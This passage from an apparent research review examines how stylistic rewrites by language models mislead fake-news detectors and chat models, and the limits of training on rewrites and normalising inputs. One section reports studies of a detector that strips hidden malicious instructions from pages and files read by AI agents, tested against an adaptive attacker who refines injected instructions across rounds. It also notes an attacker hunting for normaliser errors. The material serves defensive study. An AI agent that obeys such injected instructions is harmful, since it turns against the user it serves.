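SheepDog recovered most of the drop in score on LUN and less than half of it on PolitiFact. Nearly all the benefit came from the rewrites. Removing them lowered SheepDog's score on restyled LUN articles to 53.27, while removing the attribution loss lowered it only to 84.83.

Training on paraphrases alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a classifier ignore style. UDA, which trains BERT on paraphrases made by translating text into another language and back, scored 62.23 on the restyled LUN articles, compared with 56.35 for ordinary BERT and 80.36 for a version of SheepDog built on BERT.

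Training SheepDog to ignore style didn't measurably reduce its performance on unaltered articles, and on LUN it scored 11 points higher than RoBERTa. This is consistent with the theory, because ignoring a cue hurts performance only if the cue still works in the test data. Wu and colleagues say that LUN's test articles come from publishers absent from the training data, so a detector gains nothing from learning house styles. But they also describe splitting LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both the training and test sets. The extra training text could also have offset some of the loss from ignoring style.

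A detector might memorise a fixed set of rewriting instructions, so Park and colleagues use AdStyle to find new ones as they train the detector. In each of ten rounds, AdStyle tries 30 new instructions on 30 training articles. It keeps three that confuse the current detector, preserve meaning and differ from one another, then uses them to rewrite the whole training set.

| AUC on restyled articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Constraint (COVID-19 posts) |
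|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
| SheepDog | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.963 |
| AdStyle | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.972 |

AdStyle also did slightly better than ordinary training on unaltered PolitiFact articles. It kept its advantage on restyled articles when Gemini-Pro rewrote the test set instead of GPT-3.5, with an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.890 for SheepDog and 0.831 for ordinary training. The detectors had therefore learned something more general than how to recognise GPT-3.5's style. Using varied instructions seems to matter more than selecting them carefully. Choosing three at random from the candidates still gave an average AUC of 0.930 on PolitiFact, compared with 0.940 for the selected instructions, and the difference could be chance because the test set had only about 155 articles.

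### Rewrites with the wrong label

SheepDog and AdStyle both assume that a rewritten article is as true or false as the original. Wu and colleagues checked this only with GPT-3.5, which had also written the rewrites. The model summarised the central claim of each version and assessed whether the other version supported it. It found support in 86% to 89% of pairs, depending on the dataset and which version was summarised. The check covered training articles rewritten in an objective tone, but not the sensational rewrites or the test articles rewritten in the style of CNN or the National Enquirer.

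One printed example is a fake story whose headline claims that the police "busted" a president's daughter, although the story itself says she left the party before they arrived. The objective version's headline says only that her recent activities "raise concerns", so the rewrite removes a false claim but keeps the label "fake". Conversely, GPT-3.5 could invent a scandal to make a true story sound like the National Enquirer. The story would still be labeled as true, so the test would count a detector as wrong for correctly calling it fake.

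Like StyleAdv's search for flips, AdStyle's search tends to favour rewrites with damaged content. One instruction it selected specifies "a nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror". A true report probably couldn't be rewritten that way with its facts intact. Park and colleagues include the check on meaning to prevent wrong labels. Removing it lowered the average AUC on restyled PolitiFact articles by only about 0.01, but those test articles also inherited their labels from the originals.

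Wrong labels do the most harm when the rewriting system makes the same mistake repeatedly. For example, suppose a sentiment dataset contains 100 sincere sentences of plain praise, labelled positive. If a program rewrites 150 ironic complaints as plain praise and keeps their negative labels, 150 of the 250 sentences of plain praise will be labelled negative. A classifier that fits this data will label all plain praise negative, including the sincere sentences. With only 50 such rewrites, it would still label plain praise positive, but with 67% confidence instead of 100%.

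SheepDog's style loss has a similar effect without using the label. It pulls the prediction for a rewrite towards the prediction for the original, even if the rewrite no longer makes the same claim.

An evaluation can hide this damage if the same rewriting system produces the training and test sets, because a classifier can then raise its score by learning the system's mistakes. People would need to label at least a sample of the restyled test articles to show how much of the improvement is real. They would also need to remove bad rewrites from the training data for sentiment, where STRAP fails to preserve the label in roughly one in five rewrites into biblical style.

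### Tones missing from the training data

Training on some styles doesn't make a detector invariant to all of them. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite test articles to express joy, happiness, sadness or anger. SheepDog's accuracy on PolitiFact fell from 88.8% to between 71.7% (happiness) and 84.2% (anger). It fell by 4 to 7 points on LUN and hardly changed on GossipCop.

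Guo and colleagues improved most of these scores by giving the detector background information about each story. Accuracy on the happy PolitiFact rewrites, for example, rose to 75.6%. But GPT-4o generated this information from the original article, which wouldn't normally be available when a detector is given a restyled version. The rewrites again kept the labels of the original articles, and the researchers inspected only a subset of the rewrites by hand.

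The results for ENDEF, an older detector, show which way tone shifts the predictions. ENDEF's published accuracy and F1 imply the following error counts on GossipCop, assuming that F1 is for the fake class.

| Version of the article | Fakes missed, of 792 | True stories flagged, of 792 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 390 | 117 |
| Joy | 536 | 48 |
| Happiness | 568 | 37 |
| Sadness | 432 | 101 |
| Anger | 345 | 154 |

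The fake news detector ENDEF was more likely to accept a story after it was rewritten to sound happy and more likely to reject it after it was rewritten to sound angry. Unfamiliar language wouldn't explain these opposite effects, so the detector seems to use tone as a cue. Some happy rewrites may have dropped a false claim, which would explain some of the missed fakes, but not why false alarms on true stories fell from 117 to 37.

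Chat models can have the same weakness without any training on fake-news datasets. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on articles before and after Wu and colleagues restyled them. Accuracy on the originals ranged from 59% to 89% across the three models and three datasets, and fell to between 31% and 41% on the most damaging set of rewrites.

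The test sets are half true and half fake, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. A model scores lower only if it calls true stories fake more often than it calls fake stories fake. Unfamiliar wording alone would push accuracy towards 50%, but not below it. Either the models were following the misleading tone, or the rewrites had reversed the truth of many articles.

In a separate comparison, rewriting articles in an objective or neutral tone did little harm to accuracy, but sensational and emotional rewrites reduced it to between 58% and 83% of its original value. Every article in a set had the same kind of tone regardless of its class, so the loss of accuracy could come from unfamiliar language as well as tone. Singh and colleagues suggest testing the same rewrites on another task, such as topic classification. If accuracy fell there too, the problem would not be specific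 to judging truth.

They also measured how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins B_m by confidence and averages the gap:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Llama 3's calibration error was 0.016 on unaltered LUN articles. It rose by an average of 0.319 across the four restyled test sets, because the model was wrong much more often but remained about as confident. A platform that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss many of these mistakes.

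### Training a detector of malicious instructions

The fake-news tests used fixed rewrites, so they don't show how well SheepDog or AdStyle would resist an attacker who keeps trying. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tested a different kind of detector against an attacker who adapts. This detector protects AI agents from hostile instructions hidden in the web pages and files they read while carrying out tasks for a user. It examines each sentence and removes those it classifies as malicious. Style should not affect this label, which depends on what the agent is told to do, what the user wanted and the surrounding text.

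For training, a language model wrote three versions of each malicious instruction in each of seven styles. The detector minimised a weighted loss:

L = α · L_rewrites + (1 − α) · L_originals

A larger α gives the rewrites more influence. The researchers then tested the detector against an attacker on two benchmarks of agent tasks. The attacker revised each instruction over six rounds, using feedback from the protected agent.

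| α | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Task completion was measured with no attack present, so it shows how much the detector interferes with ordinary use. Without any detector, the agent completed 65.8% of AgentDojo tasks and 52.5% of attacks succeeded. Most of the protection therefore came from the basic detector. The restyled examples reduced the remaining risk, but they also reduced task completion by amounts that varied greatly between benchmarks. On AgentDyn, which has longer and more complex tasks, the detector eventually removed so much that the agent couldn't complete any tasks.

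One possible reason for this drawback is that Liu and colleagues restyled only the malicious sentences. A detector could learn to treat the seven styles as signs of malice and remove harmless sentences written in them. SheepDog restyles both classes, so style alone doesn't predict the label. Restyling only one class can't be the whole explanation, because a second training method had a similar drawback without using any rewritten text. That method slightly shifted the numbers representing each malicious sentence, which may have made the detector treat a wider range of sentences as malicious.

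### Restyling the input

Qi and colleagues also proposed a second remedy, which does not change the classifier F. A program n, called a normaliser, rewrites every incoming text x in a plain style, and F then classifies the rewritten text, giving F(n(x)). If n turned all versions of the same content into the same plain text, the system would be style-invariant with any classifier.

No existing program removes all of a text's style while keeping all of its meaning. STRAP's paraphraser does this roughly, but it often leaves traces of the original style and sometimes loses part of the meaning. Qi and colleagues warned about side effects on normal inputs. Two experiments give some idea of how large these effects might be, though neither tested normalisation as a defence.

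*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports how three language models classified 50 real entertainment articles before and after rewriting in the style of harder news. If a gossipy style alone had caused the false alarms, rewriting should have reduced them. Instead, the share of articles that GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 22% to 32%, because rewriting corrected 2 of its 11 mistakes but caused 7 new ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, rewriting corrected 3 mistakes and caused 3, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 1 mistake to 2. The sample is too small to show that rewriting makes false alarms more common, but the results show no reliable improvement.

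In the other experiment, Park and colleagues tested summarising as a possible attack. They had a language model summarise PolitiFact articles with no instruction about style, which is close to what a normaliser would do. An ordinary detector's AUC fell from 0.936 on the original articles to 0.852 on the summaries. With AdStyle training, it fell only from 0.946 to 0.942. A normaliser may therefore work better when combined with a classifier already trained on rewritten text.

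Normalising can't restore content that an attacker's rewrite has lost, and it can lose more. If the attacker's program and the normaliser each preserve the label 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, 64% of attacked texts will reach the classifier with their label intact. For texts that nobody has attacked, normalising lowers that share from 100% to 80%.

An attacker who can query the system is also searching for the normaliser's mistakes. An attacker with 50 tries may need to find only one wording that makes the normaliser drop a "not".
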